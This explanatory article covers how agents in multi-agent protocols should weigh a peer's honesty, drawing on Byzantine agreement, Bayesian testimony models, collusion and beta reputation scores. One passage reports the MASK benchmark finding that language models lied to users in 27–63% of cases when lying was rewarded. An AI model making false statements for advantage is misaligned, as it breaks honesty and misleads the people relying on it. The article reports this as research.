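# Prior beliefs about a peer's honesty in multi-agent protocols

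## Honesty, trust and prior belief in a protocol

A multi-agent protocol is a set of rules by which several computers, programs or people exchange messages to reach a joint result, such as a shared ledger or a common decision. These participants, or agents, are one another's peers, and none of them can check everything its peers send. How much an agent should believe a peer depends partly on its prior, which is the probability it assigned before the exchange to that peer being honest.

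Suppose a program that manages a company's database receives the message "the backup is finished, you may delete the old copy" from another program. It cannot check this because it has no access to the backup server. If it knows the sender is honest and competent, it deletes the old copy. If it knows an intruder controls the sender, it keeps the copy. It may know only that intruders control one in ten of the programs on the network. In that case, if losing the data would cost a hundred times as much as another day's storage, a one-in-ten chance of a lie is far too high, and the program should wait for confirmation from elsewhere. If it knows nothing about the sender or the network, it cannot estimate the chance of a lie, so it needs a rule that works however many programs are lying.

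### Honesty, competence, reliability and trust

"Honest" has two meanings in the relevant research. In distributed computing, an honest process follows the protocol. The rest are faulty, or Byzantine, and may do anything, including sending different messages to different peers. *Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (Ben-David, Dzulfikar and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way. In models of communication, an honest peer reports what it believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it only says what it believes, undeluded if its beliefs are correct, and truthful if its statements are true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines honesty formally: an answer is honest if the agent considers no other answer more probable.

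A peer can be honest in one sense but not the other. *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (Katz, 2021) describes a standard protocol in which processes vote on a bit, and a process that sees too little support for its own bit replaces it with the bit of a temporary leader, the "king". In the next round it sends the king's bit, whatever it originally observed. The process is honest in the distributed-computing sense because it follows the protocol, though its message no longer reports its own view. A process that kept sending its own observation would be sincere, but it would count as Byzantine because it broke the protocol.

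Neither kind of honesty guarantees that a report is true. If the backup program reads "success" in its log and passes this on, but the backup file is empty, it has followed the protocol and said what it believed, yet the database program still loses its data. The backup program lacked competence, the ability to form correct beliefs. Reliability, the probability that a report is correct, depends on both honesty and competence. If an honest peer answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability c, and a dishonest peer works out its answer equally well but reports the opposite, then a peer that is honest with probability h gives a correct report with probability hc + (1 − h)(1 − c). A peer that is very likely honest but not very competent (h = 0.9, c = 0.6) has a reliability of 0.58, as does a highly competent peer of doubtful honesty (h = 0.6, c = 0.9). The two need different remedies,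 because proof of honesty would raise the second peer's reliability to 0.9 but the first's only to 0.6.

Language models show the same separation between competence and honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked 30 models neutral questions to establish what each believed, then put them in situations that rewarded a false statement. It counted a lie whenever a model's statement contradicted its belief. The ten models whose rates it lists lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are out of date. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A prior about a peer's honesty should therefore treat competence as poor evidence.

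The method also needs a way to find out what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that when researchers cannot tell what a model believes, honesty in the sense of sincere reporting is operationally undefined. Honesty in the sense of following a protocol is easier to define, because the protocol specifies what an honest process would have sent.

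Trust here means acting on a peer's message without checking it, to a degree set by the current belief in its honesty and reliability. This is close to what the philosopher Paul Faulkner calls predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will deliver. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a richer sense used by many philosophers, who distinguish trust from mere reliance, such as relying on a chair, because only a person can betray someone. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) ties honesty to trust in this richer sense and concludes that honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, which would exclude the peers in most computer networks.

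Two points from philosophers' accounts of trust still apply to protocols. First, trust is usually trust to do a particular thing. One may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to mind a child, so a prior formed on one task may be of little use on another. Second, monitoring displaces trust. Someone who lends a car and buys extra insurance still trusts the driver, but someone who secretly follows him home to make sure he goes straight there no longer does. A protocol that works despite a few liars is more like the insurance, so using one is compatible with trusting one's peers.

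An agent can trust a dishonest peer (false trust) and let lies through, or suspect an honest one (false suspicion) and discard good information and perhaps a needed vote. *Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* reports an everyday example of false suspicion, in which eBay suspected one of the paper's authors of illicit network behaviour when they had only been browsing auction listings.

### Four states of knowledge

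An agent's knowledge of its peers can take four forms:

- Known honest: the agent can name a peer and knows it to be honest.
- Known dishonest: the agent can name a peer and knows it to be dishonest.
- Known share: the agent knows how many of its peers are dishonest, or at most how many, but not which.
- No knowledge: the agent has neither names nor numbers.

When an agent knows what share of its peers are dishonest, learning about one peer can change what it should believe about the others. If exactly three of ten peers are dishonest, each has a prior probability of 0.7 of being honest, and exposing one of the three raises that probability to 7/9, or about 0.78, for each of the other nine. If each peer had instead turned dishonest independently with probability 0.3, the exposure would leave the others at 0.7.

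Distributed computing mostly assumes that processes know their total number n and a limit t on how many may be faulty, but not how many actually are. This limit gives no prior for any single peer. With n = 10 and t = 3, for example, all ten peers might be honest, but any four must include at least one honest peer. Dufay and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI*, base their proofs on this kind of counting, where t + 1 signatures on a value show that at least one honest process started with it.

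All of this describes what an agent believes it knows, and it may be mistaken. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) studies networks in which every process lists the groups of peers that it thinks might fail together. A process is "wise" if the peers that actually fail all fall within one of its groups, and "naïve" otherwise, even if it follows the rules faithfully. A naïve process may have the "wrong friends", in the paper's words. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) notes that the guarantees of protocols for such networks may hold only for the wise processes, or only for some of them.

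Beliefs may also be shared or private. Dallot, Melnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions*, contrast a monitoring service that broadcasts one list of trustworthy nodes with nodes that each draw up their own list from the traffic they see. For networks without signatures or any limit on message delays, Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry all the way down* that private beliefs give no advantage in reaching a common decision. Whenever private assumptions allow such a decision, a single shared assumption built from them would tolerate the same failures. Private assumptions do cover some further patterns of failure, but under those patterns only simpler tasks can be solved, such as consistent broadcast. In consistent broadcast, no two recipients accept different messages from a sender, though some may accept nothing if the sender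 is faulty.

### Byzantine agreement

The standard problem for studying unreliable peers is Byzantine agreement. Lamport, Shostak and Pease named it in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), which describes generals, some of them traitors, who are camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. In the modern statement, each of n processes starts with an input value. In each round, a process sends messages, receives messages and updates its state. The network is synchronous if every message arrives before the next round begins. A protocol solves the problem if it meets three conditions.

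- Agreement: all honest processes decide the same value.
- Validity: if every honest process starts with the same value, they all decide that value.
- Termination: every honest process eventually decides.

A protocol can easily satisfy any two of these conditions. If everyone always decides 0, agreement and termination hold but validity fails. If everyone decides its own input, only agreement fails. If nobody ever decides, agreement and validity hold because no one has made a conflicting or wrong decision, but termination fails. Agreement and validity are safety conditions, which require that nothing bad happens, and termination is a liveness condition, which requires that something good eventually happens. Engineers sometimes give up one kind of condition to protect the other. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) cites protocols, such as PBFT, that stay safe when messages run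 arbitrarily late but make progress only while the network delivers messages on time.

None of the conditions requires the agreed value to be true, so agreement among honest peers does not correct errors that come from incompetence. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, writing about reliable computers with missile defence as one example, pointed out that if a broken radar supplies a meaningless reading, a solution can at most make all the processors use that same reading.

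Broadcast is a closely related problem in which a single sender has a value to distribute. All honest processes must output the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the sender's.

How many faulty processes a protocol can survive, its resilience, depends heavily on whether messages carry signatures. With unsigned messages a process knows who is speaking to it, but has no evidence of what that peer heard from others. A faulty process can invent messages it never received, deny ones it did, and tell each peer a different history. A digital signature cannot be forged, and anyone can check it, so a process can pass on a signed message as proof of what the signer sent. The classical limits for synchronous networks are these:

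| Task | Messages | Faulty processes | Most faulty in a group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or broadcast | unsigned | fewer than n/3 | 3 |
| Agreement | signed | fewer than n/2 | 4 |
| Broadcast | signed | fewer than n | 9 |

The last row means that signed broadcast needs no useful bound on the number of traitors, so even an agent that knows nothing about its peers can take part safely, provided everyone holds the same list of public keys. Agreement on inputs is harder and requires an honest majority even with signatures. Suppose two processes start with 0, two start with 1, and all four follow the protocol. The pair with 0 can't rule out that the other two are traitors imitating honest processes, in which case validity requires the answer 0. The pair with 1 must answer 1 for the same reason. Signatures don't help because nobody has forged anything, and the processes still don't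 know who is honest.

### Three processes and one traitor

The smallest case, with three processes, shows how much that knowledge matters. In *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021), Alice sends an order to Bob and Carol, who then tell each other what they received. One of the three may be a traitor, and messages are unsigned.

Alice tells Bob "attack", but Carol tells him that Alice said "retreat". If Alice is loyal and Carol is lying, Bob must attack. But Alice may instead be the traitor, having sent "attack" to Bob and "retreat" to Carol, who reports truthfully. Bob receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. If Alice is the traitor, though, Carol has "retreat" from Alice and a contrary report from Bob. By the same reasoning she must retreat, so the two honest processes make different decisions.

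Lamport and colleagues warned readers not to rely on this sort of informal argument, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a short rigorous proof, and Katz gives a similar compact one. For any supposed protocol, we can run two copies of Alice's program, one with the order 0 and one with the order 1, and connect them in a ring with one copy each of Bob's and Carol's programs. The ring goes from Alice-0 to Bob, Carol, Alice-1 and back to Alice-0, so each program has two neighbours, as in an ordinary run.

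Bob and Carol cannot rule out that a single traitorous Alice is simulating both copies of herself, so agreement requires them to output the same value. Bob also cannot rule out that Alice is loyal with order 0 and a traitorous Carol is simulating everything else, so he must output 0. By the same reasoning, Carol must output 1, since Alice may be loyal with order 1 and Bob may be the traitor, and no protocol can meet all three requirements.

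Bob knows that one of his two peers is faulty but cannot work out which. Larger groups can get around this problem. With a fourth process, each of the three recipients can relay the value it received and take the majority. A single lying recipient is outvoted, and if the sender is faulty, the three honest recipients all compute the majority of the same three values. Dufay and Wattenhofer, who work with signatures and larger groups, discard both the accuser and the accused. An honest process accuses only faulty ones, so at least one of the pair must be faulty. In a group of three, discarding both would leave only Bob.

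Signatures make agreement possible even with three processes. Carol can now claim that Alice said "retreat" only by showing Alice's signature on that order. If she can, Alice has signed two contradictory orders. Bob and Carol both end up with both orders, so they know Alice is the traitor, and they follow a rule fixed in advance, such as "when in doubt, retreat".

Without signatures, agreement is impossible with one traitor among three, but it becomes trivial if the two honest participants know from the start who the traitor is. If it is Carol, Bob ignores her and obeys Alice. If it is Alice, Bob and Carol ignore her order and apply the fixed rule. The same holds at any size. If seven of ten processes are faulty and the three honest ones all know which seven, those three can run the protocol among themselves, as Ben-David and colleagues observe of such perfect information.

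With three processes, even less prior knowledge is enough. Carol always obeys the order she receives from Alice and reports it to Bob. Bob also obeys Alice, unless he knows she is the traitor, in which case he copies Carol. The two honest processes then agree whichever of the three is the traitor, even though only Bob has any prior knowledge.

This arrangement depends entirely on Bob being right. Suppose Carol is the traitor and Bob wrongly believes it is Alice. Alice orders an attack, Carol reports "retreat", Bob copies Carol, and Alice attacks alone. Bob has made both errors, false suspicion of Alice and false trust in Carol. He would have done better with no information, because he would have obeyed Alice's order. The opposite mistake does less harm. If Alice is the traitor and Bob blames Carol, he obeys Alice, as he would have done with no information. A protocol that uses a possibly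 wrong list of suspects therefore has to guard against the mistakes that leave it worse off than having no list, while keeping as much as it can of what a correct list makes possible.

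## How one report should change belief about the claim and the speaker

An agent usually has only a probability that a peer is honest, so every message is evidence about both the matter it describes and the peer that sent it. If a stranger announces that the town's bank has burned down, a listener should become slightly more confident that the bank burned down and slightly less confident that the stranger is honest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines the size of both changes.

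Suppose an agent asks a peer whether a certain disk has failed, and the peer says yes. An honest peer reports what it believes and is right about disks 90% of the time, while a dishonest peer reports the opposite of what it believes and is right 10% of the time. Before asking, the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to the disk having failed and 0.9 to the peer being honest. It treats the two as independent because the state of the disk has no bearing on whether the peer is honest.

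| Disk | Peer | Probability before | Chance of "yes" | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| failed | honest | 0.045 | 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.191 |
| failed | dishonest | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| working | honest | 0.855 | 0.1 | 0.0855 | 0.403 |
| working | dishonest | 0.095 | 0.9 | 0.0855 | 0.403 |

The products add up to 0.212, the overall chance of hearing "yes", and dividing each product by 0.212 gives the last column. The probability that the disk has failed rises from 0.05 to about 0.19. The probability that the peer is honest falls from 0.9 to about 0.59, because most disks work and a dishonest peer is nine times as likely as an honest one to call a working disk failed. Even so, an honest mistake is now exactly as probable as a lie. If the peer had said "no", the probability that it is honest would have risen to 0.98.

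If the peer is honest with probability h, its reliability is r = 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h), and a "yes" changes the probability of a claim from p to pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)). Suppose the claim is that an old disk has failed, and this is as likely as not. Then p is 0.5 and the result is r, so a "yes" changes the probability of failure to 0.82, 0.5 or 0.18 when h is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1.

In those three cases the agent learns nothing about the peer, since honest and dishonest peers alike say yes half the time about such disks. It can judge a speaker only on questions where it already leans one way. If the peer is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the agent learns nothing about the disk from its answer but may still learn something about the peer. If such a peer says yes about an ordinary disk, the disk's probability stays at 0.05 and the peer's probability of honesty drops from 0.5 to 0.14. The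 peer's next answer, about a different disk, will then be evidence for the opposite of what it says.

### Liars who invert and liars who guess

If the agent is certain that the peer is dishonest, a "yes" about the old disk moves the claim from 0.5 to 0.1. A peer known to be honest would move it equally far in the other direction, to 0.9. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, found the same effect in simulated groups. When every member argued against its own view and every listener expected this, like-minded groups strengthened their shared opinion, as honest, trusting groups did.

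A known liar is this useful only if it always lies and the question has two possible answers. If it is asked which one of a hundred disks has failed, its lie rules out only the disk it names. A liar can also choose when to lie, which is the subject of "Dishonest agents that earn trust before betraying it".

Other liars pay no attention to the truth. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an unreliable source as a randomizer, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability a whatever the facts are. Setting a to 0.5 and leaving honest peers right 90% of the time gives different results for the old disk:

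| Prior of honesty | Belief after "yes" if dishonest peers invert | Belief after "yes" if dishonest peers guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The choice between expecting guesses and expecting inverted answers matters most when the agent wrongly suspects an honest peer. Suppose the peer correctly says yes, but the agent gives it only a 0.1 chance of being honest. An agent that expects guessing ignores good information and stays near 0.5, while one that expects inversion comes to believe, wrongly, that the disk works. The review *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives this as a practical reason to leave systematic liars out of a model, since doing so may make beliefs more accurate overall if such liars are rare.

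Bovens and Hartmann also assume that a reliable source never makes a mistake, which combines honesty and competence into a single yes-or-no property. If h is now the prior probability that a source has this property, the claim's probability after a positive report is p(h + a(1 − h)) / (ph + a(1 − h)). With the ordinary disk's numbers (p = 0.05, h = 0.9, a = 0.5), this is 0.50, compared with 0.19 in the original example. Most of the difference comes from ruling out honest mistakes. The assumption also makes the model brittle. Merdes and colleagues point out that if a source reports yes, then no, then yes on the same question, the agent must conclude that the source is unreliable and return to its prior belief about the claim.

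In Olsson's model, a source can have any reliability from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and the agent's belief is a distribution over these values. He and others in this field call the average of that distribution "trust", but "expected reliability" is clearer. After one report, only this average affects how the agent's belief in the claim changes, so an expected reliability of 0.82 gives the same 0.19 for the ordinary disk. The width of the distribution determines how fast the agent changes its mind about the speaker.

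The formula implies that a single expected message raises the speaker's expected reliability and a surprising one lowers it, whatever the agent thought of the speaker before. It also implies that the agent's belief about the claim moves towards the message if expected reliability is above 0.5 and away from the message if it is below 0.5.

### How a wrong prior entrenches itself

People judge speakers partly by what they say. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants readily downgraded a source that told them something unexpected. Over repeated reports, this habit can lead to serious errors.

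Suppose the peer inspects the ordinary disk again and again, and says yes each time. An exact Bayesian agent keeps all four rows of the first table and multiplies them afresh for each answer. A cheaper method is to store only two numbers after each answer, the probability that the disk has failed and the probability that the peer is honest, and to treat them as independent next time. The two methods soon disagree:

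| "Yes" answers | Exact: disk failed | Exact: peer honest | Shortcut: disk failed | Shortcut: peer honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The exact agent's probability that the disk has failed levels off at 0.32. Repeated yeses make a chance mistake very unlikely, which leaves either an honest peer with a failed disk (prior probability 0.045) or a lying peer with a working disk (0.095). Both explain any number of yeses equally well, so their ratio never changes.

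The agent using the shortcut ends up almost certain that the disk works and the peer is a liar. After two answers, it puts the peer's reliability below one half, so it counts each further "yes" as evidence that the disk works, which makes the next "yes" look more like a lie. If the disk has failed, the peer's repeated honest answers have convinced the agent that it works.

The shortcut fails because the first answer makes the peer's honesty and the disk's state dependent on each other. Once the peer has said yes, it is almost certainly honest if the disk has failed (0.99) but only as likely as not to be honest if the disk works (0.5). Two separate numbers can't record this dependence. Merdes and colleagues, who diagnose the problem, call agents that use the shortcut naïve Bayesians. To avoid the problem, an agent would have to remember every report and recompute from its original priors each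 time. The original prior about the speaker also keeps its influence permanently, whereas most priors matter less as evidence accumulates.

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) tested the shortcut on Olsson's model, and Merdes and colleagues extended the test to a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's. Each simulated agent began undecided about a claim, expected its only source to be about two-thirds reliable, and received ten reports. Across 21 levels of true reliability, agents that revised their opinion of the source did hardly any better than agents that kept theirs fixed.

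None of the agents detected a consistent liar, although Olsson's model can represent a source that is always wrong. An agent that starts with mild confidence in its source believes the first lie, and every later lie then fits what it already believes. Starting the agents with the true base rate of the claim helped them judge the source, especially when the claim was nearly always true or nearly always false. In those cases, though, they almost ignored what the source said.

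Groups can also divide this way. In one of Olsson's examples, two sincere agents both lean towards a claim, but each gives the other an expected reliability of only 0.38. Each therefore takes the other's support as evidence against the claim, and one of them changes sides. From then on, each hears the opposite of its own view from a peer it expects to be wrong, and grows more confident until the two are certain of opposite answers.

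von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, simulated networks of 50 agents that received data of their own and heard from their neighbours. The claim was always true. When the data were right 66% of the time, agents that revised their opinions of one another approached the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed opinions later overtook them on average. Some of the revising networks had split into stable camps, each treating contrary messages as support for its own side. At 80% and 90% the late disadvantage was barely visible.

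The obvious remedy is to check a speaker's claims against what turns out to be true, which von Sydow and colleagues call outcome-based updating. An agent can break the tie at 0.32 by inspecting the disk. This method requires access to outcomes, as do the scores described in "Trust scores from past behaviour and the starting score of a stranger".

### Whether such updating is rational

Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, defends these agents as rational. He argues that rationality in the Bayesian tradition means internal coherence. A person may start from any beliefs that obey the laws of probability, including beliefs about who is reliable. If they revise those beliefs correctly and still end up wrong, they have not been irrational.

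Critics of Olsson's model simulated 285 kinds of group and found that all of them divided to some degree. They blamed the agents' lack of self-doubt, since agents that disagree with their equals should also lose confidence in their own inquiries. Olsson replies that groups divide even when nobody makes any inquiries, so this kind of self-doubt could not have prevented the division. Groups also divided when agents did not revise their trust. He thinks they divide because agents judge messages by their expectations and allow that a source may be systematically wrong.

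His main example has two listeners, John and Mary, who hear one source repeatedly say that a claim is true. John starts with a 0.25 probability that the claim is true, and Mary starts with 0.75. Both give the source an expected reliability of 0.5, with their uncertainty spread symmetrically around that value. After twenty rounds, John is almost sure the claim is false, and Mary is almost sure it is true.

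That result depends on the shortcut. When beliefs about reliability are symmetrical around 0.5, any series of reports is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Agents who updated exactly would therefore stay at 0.25 and 0.75, however many reports the source made. An appeal to coherence does not apply to this example, because John and Mary drop a connection between their beliefs that coherence requires.

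The defence works better where people begin with different views of the speaker. Say two exact agents both give the old disk a 0.5 chance of having failed, but one puts the peer's honesty at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. After hearing the same "yes", the first moves to 0.82 and the second to 0.18, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The essay *polarization and disagreement* credits Henderson and Gebharter (2021) with the general point that background differences in trust alone can make people's beliefs diverge. If the honesty priors are wrong, only outside evidence about the peer will expose the error.

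Olsson also argues that division can benefit a group because the average belief in a true claim may rise. In one variant, John's belief starts at 0.1 and Mary's at 0.75, and they finish near 0 and 1, so the average rises from 0.425 to about 0.5. This is little help to agents that need a common decision, because the two began 0.65 apart and ended in almost complete disagreement, with John nearly certain that the true claim is false.

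### Several speakers, and speakers who collude

Agreement among independent speakers is much stronger evidence than one speaker repeating the claim. If three peers, each with a 0.9 prior of honesty, separately inspect the ordinary disk and say it has failed, the probability of failure rises from 0.05 to 0.19 after the first report, 0.52 after the second and 0.83 after the third. The first peer's probability of honesty falls from 0.9 to 0.59 after its own report, then recovers to 0.75 and 0.91 as the other two agree.

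Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found this fall and recovery in people. They told 100 participants that an economist was certain the stock market would crash within six months, which participants had thought unlikely. Ratings of the economist's reliability fell, then rose as two more economists said the same. Participants next learned that all three had studied at one school and held to the same models. Belief in the crash and in the economists' reliability dropped, and dropped further if the school had a poor reputation. A second experiment with another 100 people didn't specify the school's quality, and participants still took into account that the economists might share a weakness.

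A shared school is a mild form of dependence. Peers in a protocol may have one owner or may copy one another, and the same three yeses are then worth far less:

| How the three peers are related | Disk failed | First peer honest |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| one controller makes all honest or all dishonest | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| two repeat the first peer's answer | 0.19 | 0.59 |

If one controller runs all three peers, they are equivalent to one peer that inspects the disk three times, so the numbers match the exact columns above. An agent that wrongly assumes the peers are independent believes the disk has very probably failed, and it also trusts the colluding peers more because their reports agree.

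Even a modest chance of collusion is reason for an agent to discount agreement heavily. If it allows a 20% chance that the other peers copied the first, three yeses raise its belief in the claim to only 0.44, and ten raise it to only 0.29. Ten independent peers with a reliability of 0.82 would all be right only about 14% of the time, while peers who copy always agree, so copying is the more likely explanation when a large group is unanimous.

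Independence also explains why agreement on an odd claim can be more convincing than agreement on an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in *Testimony* (2003). Suppose exactly one disk has failed, and each peer is equally likely to know which one or to pick a disk at random. If there are two disks, the one a peer names is 75% likely to be the failed one, and a second peer naming the same disk raises this to 90%. With a hundred disks, one peer's report gives about 50%, but two matching reports give 99%, because two random guesses would rarely match. If the second peer copied the first, the figure stays at about 50%, and a liar with two identities can produce matching reports at will.

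In Bovens and Hartmann's model, however, two positive reports from one source confirm a claim more than two from independent sources whenever (1 − a)(1 − h) exceeds one half. This requires that a source is probably a randomizer (low h) and that a randomizer seldom says yes (low a). A second "yes" from the same source is then strong evidence that it is reliable. In one of their examples, the claim's probability reaches 0.80 with one source and 0.77 with two. The advantage disappears if unreliable sources lie consistently, because consistency is then no sign of reliability.

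Olsson's model treats messages as independent. He simulated 1,000 groups of agents that leaned slightly towards a claim, moderately believed one another and made no inquiries during the discussion. After ten rounds, nearly all the agents were almost certain of the claim. He suggests reading each message as a new argument, which would make some rise in confidence reasonable, but he accepts that the independence assumption makes agents lose touch with reality after a few rounds. He keeps it because it makes the model manageable and because real people also tend to presume independence until they have a concrete reason to doubt it. This default is dangerous in a protocol with hostile peers, because colluding peers can fake agreement and have good reason to hide their connection.

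## Trust scores from past behaviour and the starting score of a stranger

An agent that can later check a peer's reports can judge the peer by how often those reports were right, instead of by how surprising they were. For example, if a peer inspected forty disks and the agent later opened each one, the agent can count how often the peer was right. The hard cases are peers with no record and peers whose record somebody has faked.

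### Counting good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to turn such a count into a score. In its basic form, each interaction is either good or bad, and the peer has some unknown chance of producing a good one. The agent's belief about that chance is a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. After s good and f bad interactions, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + s, β + f). The score is the average of the new curve, which is also the probability that the next interaction will be good:

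(α + s) / (α + β + s + f)

The starting values α and β work like imaginary good and bad interactions with the peer, counted before any real ones. Jøsang and Ismail start everyone at Beta(1,1), a flat curve on which every probability of good behaviour from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. A stranger then scores 0.5, and a peer with seven good interactions and one bad one scores 0.8.

This score estimates reliability, not honesty, so an agent must convert its prior about honesty into a reliability estimate before using it as a starting score. In the disk example, a 0.9 prior probability of honesty gave a reliability of 0.82, so the corresponding starting distribution has a mean of 0.82.

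The average of the Beta distribution is the trust score, and α + β determines how firm the belief is. Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, compare one good outcome in two interactions with 100 in 200. Both records give a score of 0.5, but starting from Beta(1,1), the 95% range for the peer's true rate of good outcomes is 0.09 to 0.91 after the first record and 0.43 to 0.57 after the second. A firmer belief also changes more slowly. Beta(9,1) and Beta(90,10) both start at 0.9, but the score falls below 0.8 after two straight failures with Beta(9,1) and after thirteen with Beta(90,10).

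A threshold of 0.8 is right for an agent that loses four times as much from a bad report as it gains from a good one. Three starting beliefs lead to very different waits:

| Starting belief | Starting score | Good interactions needed to reach 0.8 | Score if the next interaction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Beta(1,9) | 0.1 | 35 | 0.78 |
| Beta(9,1) | 0.9 | none | 0.82 |

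In general, a peer that starts at Beta(α, β) needs 4β − α good interactions in a row to reach a score of 0.8, and each failure adds four to that number. The first two peers both reach 0.8, but one score is much more certain than the other. After three successes from Beta(1,1), there is still a one in sixteen chance that the peer is right less than half the time. After 35 successes from Beta(1,9), that chance is below one in ten thousand.

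These counts assume that somebody is willing to deal with the peer before it reaches 0.8. If every agent refused, no stranger starting at 0.5 or 0.1 could build a record. Agents can avoid this by giving strangers work and checking it, and the starting score then determines how many checks a newcomer needs. Three checks from a start of 0.5 may be practical where 35 from a start of 0.1 are not. A newcomer that leaves after twenty jobs can't reach 0.8 from 0.1, however honest it is.

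### Long records and forgetting

A peer that starts with a Beta(1,1) prior scores 0.99 after 100 good interactions. It can then fail 24 times in a row and still score 101/126, just above 0.8. The failures might follow a change of owner or a break-in, or the peer may have planned them from the start, as in "Dishonest agents that earn trust before betraying it".

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the old counts each time new feedback arrives. At λ = 1 nothing is forgotten, and at λ = 0 only the latest rating is kept. At λ = 0.9, the count of successes never exceeds ten, however long the run, and the peer's score falls below 0.8 at its second consecutive failure instead of its twenty-fifth.

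Forgetting also makes false suspicion more common. At λ = 0.9, an honest peer that is right 90% of the time drops below the threshold whenever two of its failures come within eight interactions of each other, and more than half its failures are followed by another that soon. If λ is two-thirds or less, no peer that starts from Beta(1,1) can reach 0.8. Forgetting also lets a peer regain trust quickly after cheating. A peer that cheats twice after a long good record needs only three good interactions to get back above the threshold.

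No single rate of forgetting suits every peer. Wang and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, because an agent that forgets quickly can follow changes in a peer's behaviour but has little evidence left to judge by. They treat the peer's old record like a witness's report and give it less weight when it predicts recent behaviour badly.

A forgetting factor has no effect while a peer is silent. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) score cars and roadside sensors that share sightings of traffic. They argue that an agent should become less sure of a peer it has not observed for a while. In one of their methods, belief drifts back to its starting point. Each step replaces α with (1 − ω)α + ωα₀, where α₀ is the starting value, and updates β in the same way.

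The weakness of the starting score then comes back too. If ω is 0.1 per day, a peer that started at Beta(9,1) and fell to 0.45 after being caught cheating ten times climbs back above 0.8 after twenty days of silence. An honest peer that started at Beta(1,9) and earned a score of 0.92 through 100 successes loses its standing after ten days of silence.

Hallyburton and Pajic also let bad evidence count for more than good, on the view that trust should be slow to build and quick to lose. If each failure counts five times, the peer with 100 successes can fail only four times, instead of 24, and still be trusted. However, the score of a peer that is right 95% of the time then settles at 0.79, so an agent with a threshold of 0.8 will distrust it indefinitely.

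### Discarded names and false identities

A peer that can change its name can escape a low score without waiting for its past frauds to be forgotten. Under a Beta(9,1) prior, it can defraud two partners, discard the name when its score falls to 0.75, and return under a new name at 0.9. Under Beta(1,1), a new name needs three honest jobs to reach a score of 0.8 before each fraud, and under Beta(1,9) it needs 35.

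The share of newcomers who are honest depends on the starting score, so setting the score to match that share can change the share. Suppose 90 honest peers and ten cheats join a network, and a generous starting score of 0.9 encourages each cheat to use ten names in turn. Other agents then meet 190 names, of which only 47% belong to honest peers, so 0.9 is far too high a starting score for a new name even though 90% of the peers are honest.

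Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, prove that free name changes make some distrust of newcomers unavoidable. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up the history of every name. In each round, a fixed share of players leave and newcomers replace them.

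If names are permanent, players can welcome strangers and punish only known cheats, and everyone cooperates. But a cheat who can change names at will can return as a stranger. Players could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for the whole community.

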